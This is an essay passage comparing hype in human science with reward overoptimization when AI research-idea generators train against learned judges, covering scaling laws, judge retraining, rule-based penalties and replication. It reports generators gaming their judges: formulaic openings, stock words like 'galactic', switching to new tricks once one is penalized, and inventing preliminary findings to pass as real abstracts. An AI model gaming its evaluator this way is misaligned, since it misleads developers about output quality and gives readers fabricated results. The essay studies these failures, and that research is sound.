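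Taken literally, the law also suggests that Scientific Judge can withstand a lot of optimization pressure. The data would become the limiting factor only at about 13.5 nats, which best-of-n would reach with about two million ideas per prompt.

I would not rely on that number. The theory treats the quality of each output as independent, so comparing two ideas provides no information about a third. A real judge generalizes from one idea to another, which could make the law too pessimistic. The theory also assumes that each output could answer a fixed share $p$ of prompts, and the favorable case above sets $p$ to 1. But a paper about black holes can't serve as a follow-up to one about protein folding. If only one output in a thousand suits a given prompt, the upper limit drops from 5.3 to 3.8 standard deviations and the theorem no longer guarantees any gain. It also requires that the pairs be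 chosen without regard to quality, whereas Tong and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different citation counts.

The most important assumption is that the labels come from the gold reward itself, either exactly or with random noise. Citations don't fit this assumption. If bold abstracts attract citations, much of the dataset carries the same bias, and the judge learns it more thoroughly as pairs are added. The law would then limit the gain in predicted citations but leave open what happens to quality. It also doesn't locate the point where quality starts to fall, because the judge in the proof makes the best possible estimate from its data, and optimizing harder against such an estimate can't lower the expected quality.

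The experiments are good evidence for the shape of the law, but only in a narrow setting. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each judge, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest judge with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. This difference is too small to readily confirm the square root, though its advantage was clearer for the larger judges. The law also held for an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. They leave human preferences and actual training of a generator to future work.

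A judge's test accuracy is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with how well models perform after training against those reward models. So the accuracy of the judge used to train Tong and colleagues' generator, Scientific Thinker, doesn't show how many nats of pressure that judge can withstand. Kim and colleagues recommend test pairs that differ as little as possible apart from correctness. For a judge of research, that would mean comparing good and bad ideas with equally polished write-ups.

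### Counting the verdicts

Even if KL divergence can't settle the comparison, it should be possible to count how much feedback each side receives. An accept-or-reject decision conveys at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and less if one outcome is more likely. With a 20% acceptance rate it conveys

$$-0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}.$$

A scientist who makes 100 submissions in a career therefore gets at most about 72 bits from the decisions.

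The 112,000 verdicts in Tong and colleagues' training run each carry less than one bit of information because they overlap. If idea A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. The eight ideas for each seed paper can be ranked in 40,320 orders, so a complete ranking carries at most 15.3 bits, or about 61,000 bits for all 4,000 papers.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a stricter count of roughly one bit per sampled output, because the learning algorithm reduces everything about an output to a single number. By that count, the run's 32,000 ideas gave the generator 32,000 bits, as much feedback as about 440 scientific careers, or about 1,550 if every verdict counts as a full bit. The run was small compared with the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, which Thinking Machines puts at 5.3 million outputs.

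The number of bits is a poor guide to how much a writer changes, even when the ratio is several hundred to one. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) discusses why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, even though it gets far less information from each token than ordinary language-model training. Its proposed explanation is that the few bits all concern the rewarded task, and that the model already has most of the abilities it needs. The post is explicitly speculative, and it assumes that the reward measures what the developers want.

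If the reward favors hype, a few well-targeted verdicts might be enough to change the generator's tone, because it can already write boldly. A scientist who can already write an enthusiastic abstract also needs very little feedback to start doing so. Choosing among eight styles takes only three bits if the feedback is clear, and a career provides up to 72.

### How scientists manage with so few trials

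A count of decisions leaves out the selection that authors do before they submit a paper. An author can imagine a skeptical referee, try several openings, and submit only the one that seems most likely to work. Choosing among ten versions this way is best-of-10 against an imagined reviewer, or 1.4 nats, compared with 0.81 nats for a panel that funds the best of five. Many authors also review papers themselves, so they have some idea of what persuades a reviewer.

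Foresight is clearly not unique to human scientists, since generators have a version of it too. In an example from Tong and colleagues, Scientific Thinker works through its idea, tests its "academic value", brainstorms titles and considers what the abstract must include before it writes the answer. A single example can't show how much this planning helps.

Referees also give authors much more than a decision. A referee who writes "the significance is unclear" has told the author what to change, which might take many bare rejections to work out. AI training provides some evidence for this. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), written critiques of earlier failures cut the number of steps to convergence by more than half. Halving the number of trials would not close a gap of several hundred to one, but a scientist may get more out of a critique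 than that system did. Reviews can also discourage hype, since referees sometimes ask authors to tone down their claims.

Copying lets scientists learn from other people's trials. Anyone planning an application can read the roughly 900,000 abstracts of funded projects in the NIH archive. If each project was chosen over four rejected applications, the archive would reflect about 4.5 million decisions and 3.3 million bits, some 30 to 100 times what Tong and colleagues' generator received. But nobody reads the whole archive. It also leaves out the rejected applications, so copying from it can spread habits that never helped anyone win funding.

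In the natural-selection account of bad science, selection also pushes science toward hype, even if individual scientists learn nothing. But selection is slow, and the 1.5 nats of added hype in NIH abstracts took 35 years to accumulate. Training a generator avoids this delay because one run changes every copy of the model at once.

### How hard do developers push in practice?

The comparison so far has assumed that generators receive intense training, but some don't. Scientific Thinker's single training pass involved between about 31 and 250 updates, depending on whether its batch size of 128 counts seed papers or individual ideas. Its KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, compared with 0.03 when Tong and colleagues trained the judge. By the formula in their paper, the penalty for moving 10 nats from the starting point would be 0.01, while the best idea in a cleanly ranked group has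 an advantage of about 1.5. The short run and small learning rate probably did much more than the penalty to keep the generator near its starting point.

Gao and colleagues suggest the judge's score as another measure, since best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike by it. Win rates allow a similar comparison here. If a judge ranks outputs consistently, the best of n beats a fresh draw from the same model n/(n + 1) of the time, so the best of five wins 83% of the time. Scientific Thinker's larger version beat its untrained self in 81.5% of comparisons on papers from the training period, and the smaller one did so in 76.5%. By this measure, 112,000 verdicts moved the generator about as far as picking the best of three to five ideas, which is close to a panel funding one application in five.

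This probably understates how hard training pushes, because three other language models did the judging. Noise in their verdicts pulls win rates towards 50%, and they might not share the weaknesses the generator had learned to exploit in its own judge. Still, it is a useful check on the idea that a huge number of verdicts must mean a huge change.

But quality can start to fall even in a short training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged whether the models' summaries were better than human ones. Quality rose and then fell, much as it had with separate reward models. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, quality peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data.

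Rafailov and colleagues found that models kept closer to their starting point relied more heavily on answer length, as did smaller models. They suggest that a model with limited capacity falls back on simple features. If the same is true of research ideas, keeping a generator close to its starting point would reduce the total change but could make a larger share of it cosmetic.

Human pressure is therefore far weaker than training pressure when we compare the formal decisions one scientist receives, or how quickly a whole field can change. This doesn't hold for every generator, or for a research community that has been copying its most successful members for decades. A more durable difference is that training can go further. Few applicants stray far from the usual amount of hype, and the average moved by perhaps 1.5 nats over 35 years. A developer can keep training a generator for as long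 as the judge's score goes up, which may be long after the research has started to get worse.

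## What changes when the judge cannot learn to discount hype?

Human reviewers can learn to discount hype and a frozen judge can't, but discounting may not keep scientists' hype in check. In a small economic model, authors produce just as much hype even when reviewers see through it completely. So training a generator against a frozen judge may not remove any restraint that scientists face.

### Why authors hype to reviewers who expect it

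The model's logic comes from *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999), which is about managers whose wages depend on how able employers think they are. Employers can only infer ability from performance, so a manager can look more able by working harder. Employers know this and allow for the effort they expect, but the manager still has to make that effort, because working less than expected would make them look less able. Economists call this signal jamming. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the original paper without changing the results qualitatively.

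Now replace effort with hype. A piece of work has quality $q$, the author adds hype $h$, and the judge sees only the total, $q + h$. Each point of judged quality is worth $b$ to the author. Hype costs the author $ch^2/2$, so a little exaggeration is almost free and each further bit costs more than the last. (For a scientist, $c$ might reflect the risk that somebody checks, and for a generator it might reflect the KL penalty.)

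Suppose first that the judge takes everything at face value, as a frozen judge does. The author's payoff is

$$b(q + h) - \tfrac{1}{2}ch^2.$$

One more unit of hype gains the author $b$ and loses them $ch$, so the author adds hype until the two are equal, at $h = b/c$. The judge then overrates all work by $b/c$.

Next, suppose the judge has learned to expect this much hype and subtracts it. The payoff becomes

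$$b\left(q + h - \tfrac{b}{c}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}ch^2.$$

The judge's estimate is now exactly right. But the amount the judge subtracts doesn't depend on what this author does, so one more unit of hype still adds $b$ to the author's payoff and subtracts $ch$ from it. The author therefore chooses $h = b/c$ again. An author who stopped hyping would be underrated, because the judge would still subtract the expected amount of hype.

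With $b = 2$, the numbers look like this:

| | Costly hype ($c = 1$) | Cheap hype ($c = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Hype the author adds | 2 | 20 |
| Overrating by a frozen judge | 2 | 20 |
| Overrating by a judge who expects the hype | 0 | 0 |
| Author's payoff, frozen judge | 2q + 2 | 2q + 20 |
| Author's payoff, judge who expects the hype | 2q − 2 | 2q − 20 |
| Payoff from stopping alone, judge who expects the hype | 2q − 4 | 2q − 40 |

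Under a judge who expects hype, authors would all be better off if nobody exaggerated, since exaggerating takes effort and gains them nothing. But an author who stopped alone would be underrated, because the judge would still discount their claims. A manager's extra effort at least produces something for the employer, whereas the effort put into hype is wasted.

Discounting therefore protects readers from being misled by hype but does little to stop authors from using it. That fits the NIH record fairly well. A long rise in promotional language doesn't show that reviewers were misled, because the same rise could happen with reviewers who fully discounted the hype, if it became easier to produce or success became more valuable.

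### When hype becomes very cheap

As $c$ approaches zero, $b/c$ grows without limit, but real scoring scales have a maximum. A frozen judge might score two papers, of quality 3 and 8, on a scale from 0 to 10. With $c = 1$, both authors add 2 points of hype and the papers score 5 and 10. The judge overrates both but ranks them correctly. With $c = 0.1$, the weaker paper's author can add 7 points of hype, gaining 14 and losing 2.45, so both papers score 10.

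Overrating is a fairly mild problem as long as the judge overrates everything equally, because anyone who wants the best idea can still pick it. But when two ideas both reach the maximum score of 10, the scores no longer show which is better. Someone who knows that the authors exaggerate can discount both scores by the same amount, but the scores will still be equal.

Differences between authors distort the judge's scores well before the ceiling. Suppose half of the authors have $c = 1$ and half have $c = 0.1$, and the judge can't tell which is which. The first group, the careful authors, add 2 points of hype and the others add 20, for an average of 11. If the judge subtracts 11 from everyone, careful authors score 9 points too low and the others 9 points too high. A worthless paper with 20 points of hype then outscores a careful author's paper of quality 17.

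The judge's best response is to trust appearances less. If true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best linear rule, once authors have adjusted to it, gives only about 0.40 points of credit for each point of apparent quality. Hype then falls from 2 and 20 points to about 0.8 and 8.1, but authors who do better research also get only about 40% of the credit for it. If this continued for long, careful authors would lose jobs and grants to exaggerators, as in the natural-selection account of bad science.

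### A flat discount makes no difference to training

In the model so far, the judge knows the usual amount of hype and subtracts it from every score. This flat discount would change almost nothing in reinforcement learning. If the judge takes 2 points off all eight ideas in a group, each idea stays the same distance above or below the group's average, and the generator gets the same training signal. A flat discount also cancels out in Tong and colleagues' tournament, where the judge only compares pairs.

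To change what the generator learns, the judge has to recognize hype in the particular text and refuse to give credit for it. This targeted discount does alter the author's incentives. If the judge can spot a share $d$ of the hype, one more unit brings in only $b(1-d)$, and hype settles at

$$h = \frac{b(1-d)}{c}.$$

With $b = 2$ and $c = 0.1$, a judge that spots 90% of the hype reduces it from 20 to 2, enough to offset a tenfold fall in the cost of hype. The judge then overrates the work by only 0.2 points.

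Human reviewers can in principle discount hype in two ways. They can expect a certain amount of boasting from everyone, and they can skip the adjectives and read the methods section. Losing the first, flat discount is a minor problem for a developer choosing among ideas, because overrating them all equally doesn't change their ranking. The second, targeted discount matters more. A frozen judge may have learned some of it from its training examples, but it can't learn to recognize new kinds of hype.

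### Do human reviewers discount?

If reviewers could discount exactly the hype in each paper, promotional language would have no relation to their verdicts on papers of equal quality. Funding data from the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the NIH don't seem to fit this, because more promotional applications won more often, but the data couldn't separate the effect of hype from that of better ideas.

In *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026), Yang and Zhang tried to hold novelty constant. They collected 15,328 papers from 2016 to 2021 in *Nature Communications*, a journal that publishes referee reports. A language model picked out the sentences in each introduction that promoted the paper's contribution, and Yang and Zhang counted the promotional words in them using an extended version of the 139-word NIH list. Each sentence about novelty in the referee reports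 scored 2 for praise, 1 for a neutral remark and −1 for criticism. They measured each paper's actual novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were.

Yang and Zhang then split the papers into three equal groups by novelty. In the two less novel groups, promotional language had no significant relation to the referees' scores. In the most novel group, more promotional language was associated with higher scores. Yang and Zhang suggest that promotion helps referees see a real contribution but fails when there is little to see. If so, referees would be fairly good at discounting promotion where the work doesn't support it.

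The evidence for it is thin. All of these papers were accepted, so the data exclude any paper that was rejected because its overblown introduction annoyed the referees. A referee's neutral remark about novelty also adds a point, so an introduction that talks a lot about novelty could raise the paper's score just by getting referees to mention it. The regressions explain only about 1% of the variation in scores. Yang and Zhang conclude that excessive promotion "backfires" for less novel papers, but their coefficients for that group are slightly positive and not significant.

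Promotional words also had almost no correlation with the measure of novelty (0.02). If the measure is accurate, hype is a very poor guide to how novel a paper is, and referees of the most novel papers had little reason to reward it. But it is just as possible that reference lists capture little of what authors and referees mean by novelty, in which case the three groups aren't very informative.

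Among papers of middling novelty, those with more promotional words tended to divide their referees more. A flat discount can't explain this, even if each referee subtracts a different amount, because the gap between two referees' scores would be the same however much hype a paper contained. The result makes more sense if referees differ in how much credit they give to hype, since some may be impressed while others see through it or find it irritating.

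In 2014 Boutron and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 300 clinicians read abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Half saw the abstract with its original spin, meaning wording that made the treatment look better than the result justified, and half saw a version without the spin. Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment as more beneficial, by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They also rated the trial as somewhat less rigorous, so some of them apparently noticed a problem, but this didn't cancel the effect of the spin. Unlike referees, who have the full paper and some weeks to review it, clinicians reading a single abstract are in much the same position as a judge that sees only titles and abstracts.

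### When polish became cheap

Good prose used to take time and skill, so it was a reasonable clue that the authors had been careful elsewhere. Bietti and Bangerter (2026) argue in *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing* that language models have changed what good prose signals by making scientific text easier to produce. In terms of the model, $c$ fell, first for the scientists who adopted the tools early. For a few years, reviewers have therefore faced the mixture of low-effort and high-effort presentation that makes a single discount fail.

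There is large-scale evidence that complex writing has stopped being a reliable clue to a paper's quality. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints and 28,000 peer-review reports. Scientists who began drafting manuscripts with language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. The use of these tools also reversed the relationship between writing complexity and paper quality, and journals and preprint servers received more manuscripts that were "linguistically complex but substantively underwhelming".

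A reviewer who had learned the old rule would now have to forget it, or even reverse it for papers written with AI. A correlation between style and quality doesn't show whether reviewers have done so. Editors who stop trusting the prose may not get better at judging the science. They could instead rely on the author's name and university, which can also predict quality without measuring it.

If a frozen judge was trained mostly on papers from before 2023, it may well have learned to reward complex writing, which was a mildly useful sign of quality in those papers. The research generator is a language model and can produce complex writing as easily as simple writing. The judge would therefore keep rewarding complexity in the generator's papers, where it no longer indicates quality.

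### Judges can drift toward hype

A judge can learn without becoming more skeptical. The NIH uses funding announcements to tell applicants what it is looking for. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) searched 16,495 of these announcements for the same 139 adjectives they had counted in applications. The adjectives' overall frequency rose by 41%, from 7,737 words per million in 1992 to 10,914 in 2020. That is about 1.2% a year, compared with 2.2% a year in successful applications between 1985 and 2020.

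The total is weaker evidence than it looks because "key", "senior" and "scientific" often just describe staff or requirements in an announcement. Together, these three words gained 2,041 occurrences per million, equal to nearly two thirds of the net increase. Millar and colleagues warn that words such as "key" and "scalable" may not be hype in this setting.

Individual words provide better evidence. Of the 138 adjectives that appear in the announcements, 55 had trends that correlated with their trends in applications, and the correlation was above 0.9 for nine of them, including "impactful" and "transformative". "Transformative" didn't appear in the 1992 announcements. Millar and colleagues compared the two trends within the same years, so the correlations can't show who started the trend. Applicants may have copied the NIH, or NIH staff may have picked up the vocabulary from applications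 and from colleagues, who are often scientists too.

If the funder asks for "transformative" research, a reviewer can hardly penalize an applicant for using the word. In the model, this reviewer is a judge who adds credit for hype when they should subtract it. A machine judge could end up doing the same if developers update it with recent human verdicts. If experts have become used to more hype, or have come to like it, a newer judge will learn that preference more faithfully than an older one would.

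### Retraining the judge on the generator's latest outputs

Developers can give a machine judge something like a reviewer's experience by retraining it during the project. They train the generator for a while, collect its latest outputs, obtain new verdicts on them, and add these examples to the judge's training data. Phrases that the generator has started to overuse now appear in both good and bad outputs, so the judge can learn to discount those particular phrases as signs of quality. The generator then trains against the improved judge.

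Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on general instructions, each adding comparisons for 1,000 instructions. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model stood in for the human labellers. Here it had 7 billion parameters, while the judges had 70 or 160 million. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the generator had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and it ended up below zero. In later rounds it stayed positive even at that distance, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold reward narrowed. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every version of the method they used.

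Judges trained on the comparisons from all rounds did better than judges trained only on the newest ones, presumably in part because they had more data. Restarting the generator from its original state each round worked best. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training a generator that had already overoptimized, it usually failed to recover, even with a better judge. By then its outputs had become less varied, which left training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. A scientific community can't restart this way. Its reviewers may improve, but new doctoral students still learn to write from the existing literature.

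Wolf and colleagues' labeller was also ideal in that no output could mislead it, because the gold model's verdict was defined as the truth. In a real project, human experts provide the new verdicts, and if spin affects them as it affected the clinicians, retraining will leave that part of the bias in place. More rounds can make the judge agree more closely with the experts, but can't make it better than they are at assessing quality.

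### Closing one loophole at a time

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained generators for clinical counselling and creative writing, where quality is hard to verify. With a frozen judge, the judge's score kept rising while an outside benchmark for each task first improved and then declined. By the end of the run, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

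To see whether better training data would help, the team collected the tricks that the counselling generator had used and built about 15,000 pairs, each with one reply that used a trick and one that didn't. They added these to the roughly 30,000 examples in the judge's training set and retrained it. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a generator against the new judge, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the generator used mostly different tricks.

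The simple model can account for this if hype comes in many forms, some harder for the generator to use than others. The generator starts with the easiest form and moves to the next easiest once the judge stops rewarding it, much as grant applicants wrote "critical" more often and "important" less. Each time this happens, the remaining forms should be a little harder to use, so hype would decline gradually over many rounds. That would be consistent with the shrinking but persistent overoptimization in Wolf and colleagues' four rounds.

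However, Baldo and colleagues retrained their judge only once, and not in the way most likely to succeed. Their new pairs covered only tricks already on the list. They also required each preferred reply to have a high score from the old judge, so some of the old judge's preferences carried over to the new one. New judgments from clinical psychologists might have worked better.

Their own solution leaves the judge frozen and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent outputs, looks for suspicious patterns among those the judge rewarded, and may add one new rule. A second model checks every output against the current rules, and each violation subtracts half a point. This works quite well. In counselling, the benchmark score near the end of training was 3.84, compared with 3.39 using the frozen judge alone, and the best score during training was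 also higher. But the habit of starting with "Okay" spread just as before until a rule explicitly covered it.

The system can penalize a habit only after it has recurred across several outputs. It should be good at catching a generator that calls every idea a "unified framework". An idea that overstates its novelty in its own particular way is harder to catch, because noticing that requires knowing the literature. Using a stricter prompt to make the judge more skeptical from the start would be simpler still, but it would only help with exaggeration the judge can already recognize.

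### A judge that learns at every step

Developers can also train the judge and the generator at the same time. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) did this for scientific abstracts in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Their judge learns to tell real abstracts from generated ones, and the generator earns a reward for abstracts the judge takes to be real.

The first comparison was with a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Haiku saw a generated abstract next to a real biomedical one and had to pick the real one. The generator's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With the judge that kept learning, nearly all abstracts were biomedical, and their variety fell at first but then recovered. Freezing may not explain all of the difference, because the learning judge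 was also a different model, trained on real abstracts, and it gave graded rewards where Haiku could only give 0 or 1.

In a second experiment, the generator received only the title of a real NIH grant and wrote an abstract for it. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and then recovered, while its accuracy on older ones stayed high. Bou and colleagues interpret this as a cycle in which the generator finds a feature that fools the judge, and the judge then learns to recognize it. Such a cycle resembles an arms race between hype and discounting that takes place over hours. By the end of training, evaluators who had or were pursuing a biomedical PhD mistook the generated abstract for the real one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training.

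The generator's later abstracts contained hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings it had made up, presumably because real grant abstracts tend to include such findings. A judge of this kind can learn to discount anything that makes generated abstracts look different from real ones, but that doesn't teach it to discount an invented result that looks genuine.

The same reasoning applies to promotional language, which Bou and colleagues did not measure. By 2020, 97% of NIH abstracts contained at least one listed promotional word, so an abstract with none would look slightly odd to the judge. An abstract with five times the usual number would also look odd. Training against such a judge should therefore prevent a runaway increase in hype, but it should also pull hype toward the current human level from either side.

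The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that updating the judge isn't enough if the judge and generator merely settle on a better-hidden form of exploitation. It also reports that judges trained purely on self-generated rewards often fail and need outside human preference data.

### How quickly can a judge keep up?

A judge that learns slowly may still do well if the author changes slowly too. In the NIH archive, hype rose by about 1.75 standard deviations in 35 years, or 0.05 a year. A reviewer whose idea of a normal abstract was ten years out of date would underestimate the usual amount of hype by half a standard deviation, which is noticeable but not disastrous. AI writing tools were a much harder test, because they changed presentation within two or three years, while many reviewers had habits formed over decades.

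A generator changes much faster than human authors do, but its judge can too, if the developer chooses not to freeze it. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling run, the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost nothing to about 60% in 200 training steps. At an even pace, that is about 1.5 percentage points between one possible rule change and the next. Bou and colleagues' judge could update at every step, and they skipped some updates to keep it from improving too quickly for the generator to learn. Relative to how fast the author changes, both systems can react sooner than a community of reviewers probably does.

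Neither fast system used new expert verdicts during training, though. One used a language model to identify bad habits, and the other measured resemblance to real abstracts. Expert verdicts take much longer to obtain. If each of 40 updates in a 200-step run needed 1,000 new comparisons, as many as in one of Wolf and colleagues' rounds, and each comparison took an expert two minutes, the run would require more than 1,300 hours of expert time. An expert with only two minutes is also likely to judge a research idea by how well it is written rather than by whether it is any good.

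## Do replication and reputation restrain scientists, and does training have an equivalent?

Replication, like peer review, can restrain a scientist who exaggerates. If other scientists repeat the work and fail to get the same result, the author's standing may suffer. In the hype model, this threat is part of $c$, what the author stands to lose by exaggerating. It has force only if somebody tests the claim, the failure becomes known, and the author then suffers for it. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so the threat is weak if any one of them is unlikely.

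Most of the evidence comes from psychology, which has spent more than a decade checking its own published findings. Other fields may work differently.

### Does anybody check?

According to *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting*, replications are very rare, at least in behavioural research.

When someone does repeat an experiment, the original result often fails to replicate. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) summarizes three large projects that repeated experiments from leading journals. In psychology, 39% of the replications found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97% of the original experiments. The success rate was 61% for 18 economics studies and 62% for 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

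Many scientists had apparently suspected as much. Experts bet on the outcomes in prediction markets before the replications, and the market prices predicted the results well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers let the doubtful papers through because they apply lower standards to interesting results. Their data can't test this explanation, but if it is right, scientists privately discount bold claims and still reward them.

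Plain errors often go uncorrected too. *Correction notices in psychology* reports about one correction per 100 published articles. It also cites a study of 35 articles with published data from the journal *Cognition*. In 24 of them, at least one number could not be reproduced independently, and 13 still had such a problem after the original authors helped. So probably far more than one in 100 articles need correction.

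### Do other scientists notice a failure?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tracked citations to 80 papers from the three projects. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated. That is a large gap. The average paper received 3 to 6 citations a year in the top psychology journals and about 40 in *Nature* or *Science*. The gap did not change significantly after the replication results were published. Only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

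The first of these findings is less secure than the others. *Revised* (2019), an online analysis of 99 studies from the psychology project, found practically no difference in citations between studies that replicated and studies that didn't. But the margin of error is wide enough that replicable studies could have anywhere from about a third fewer citations to about 50% more. The analysis also looked at how often researchers cited their own studies, since they would almost certainly have known about a failed replication. It found no significant difference there either, before or after the results came out in 2015.

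In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) examined whether papers lost citations after they failed to replicate, using 98 articles published in 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, but this reduction was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

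Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a clearer effect in a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They projected each paper's later citations from its citations before the failure. Afterwards, the papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% below the projected 24.1, and the shortfall grew over time. But without a comparison group of papers that had replicated, the effect of a failed replication can't be separated from a general loss of faith in older psychology. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this kind of confounding.

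These results conflict less than they seem to. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, the gap of 16 citations a year narrowed by about 1.2, or 8%, after the replications, though this too could be chance. A decline of 5% to 15% would fit all three studies.

Even prominent failed replications seem to have only modest effects on how a finding is cited. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* covers four findings that prominent multi-laboratory replications had strongly contradicted. According to Clark and colleagues' summary, favorable citations fell and unfavorable ones rose, both by a little.

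### Does the author pay?

By the time a paper is known to have failed to replicate, its author has usually had years to benefit from it. The typical paper in Clark and colleagues' sample came out in 2007 and failed to replicate in 2017. In those ten years, a young researcher could have used it to get a job, a grant and a permanent position.

The penalty is easier to see when a journal retracts a paper. In *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who hadn't. Citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10%. They fell more for eminent scientists than for less prominent ones when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but not detectably more when it followed an honest mistake.

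Scientists seem to judge a failed replication even more gently. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek surveyed researchers, students and the American public for *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016). Respondents cared more about how a scientist pursued the truth and reacted to the failure than about whether the original finding was correct. They also preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results. However, the researchers surveyed believed that the scientist with exciting results would do better professionally.

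*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collects 13 statements by psychologists about why they lost confidence in one of their own published findings. A survey across disciplines found that such doubts were surprisingly common but rarely entered the public record. If admitting a mistake is good for a scientist's reputation, we would expect more scientists to do it publicly.

### Hype is harder to punish than error

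Unlike fraud and error, hype usually leaves no trace such as an invented dataset or a number that doesn't follow from the data. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers and had language models score how far each one went beyond the evidence in the rest of the paper. They say overstated claims are rarely false outright. More often, researchers tested a method on two datasets and wrote as if it worked in general. A replication on the same two datasets would succeed without exposing the exaggeration.

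A result can count as successfully replicated even if the original paper exaggerated it. In the three replication projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy analysed, the effects that replicated were on average only 75% as large as originally reported. Experiments also can't refute promotional words such as "transformative".

The penalty a scientist can expect is therefore small. Suppose other researchers try to replicate one paper in 20, which is probably generous, that half of the attempts fail, and that a failure costs the paper 14% of its later citations. The expected loss is

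$$0.05 \times 0.5 \times 14\% = 0.35\%$$

of later citations. If the claim is so bold that somebody is certain to test it, the loss rises to 7%. Either way, the author can keep most of the benefit.

Some scientists surely hold back more than this calculation justifies, because they care about being right or because they overestimate the danger. The calculation also leaves out informal damage to reputation, such as when colleagues stop inviting someone to collaborate. In some fields, researchers test claims by using them. If a new chemical reaction doesn't work, chemists who try to use it will find out within days, whether or not they publish a replication.

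Replication and reputation seem to restrain fraud somewhat, error less, and hype hardly at all. Scientists face a stronger restraint earlier, because they have to do a study before they can write it up, and the study may not work. They can describe a disappointing result generously, but presenting it as a success takes fraud, or at least very selective reporting. Grant applicants don't face this restraint because they write before they have results, and neither does a research generator that only proposes ideas.

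### What a generator never finds out

Nobody carried out the ideas that Tong and colleagues' generator produced, so an idea that would have failed on the first day could earn as much reward as one that would have worked.

Reputation helps people because they can't punish most exaggerations when they happen, and have to remember the few they catch. The generator carries no record from one idea to the next, but it has less need of one because a penalty for one idea in training changes the parameters that produce all later ideas. Training lacks a reliable test, but if it had one, the generator would need no reputation.

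A judge trained on citations doesn't supply it. If a failed replication reduces a paper's citations by around 10%, the judge's training data will be almost the same as if nobody had run the replication. The data could even point the wrong way. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample, papers that failed had an average of 153 more citations than papers that replicated, a lead that would often be large enough to decide a pair in Tong and colleagues' training data. A judge trained on such pairs would often learn to prefer the paper that was wrong. (Most of their pairs come from physics, where this may not happen.)

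Von Hippel compares new scientists who rely on an untrustworthy literature to explorers setting off for the Kong Mountains, a nonexistent range that mapmakers copied from one another for decades. A scientist who tries to build on a false finding will at least discover that it's false. A generator trained on citations is rewarded for producing the claim without having to test it.

Checking the text against itself won't help much either. James and colleagues' method compares a paper's claims with the results in the same paper, but an idea has no results yet.

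### What happens when people carry out the ideas

The most direct test of a research idea is to do the research. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, without revealing their source. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method.

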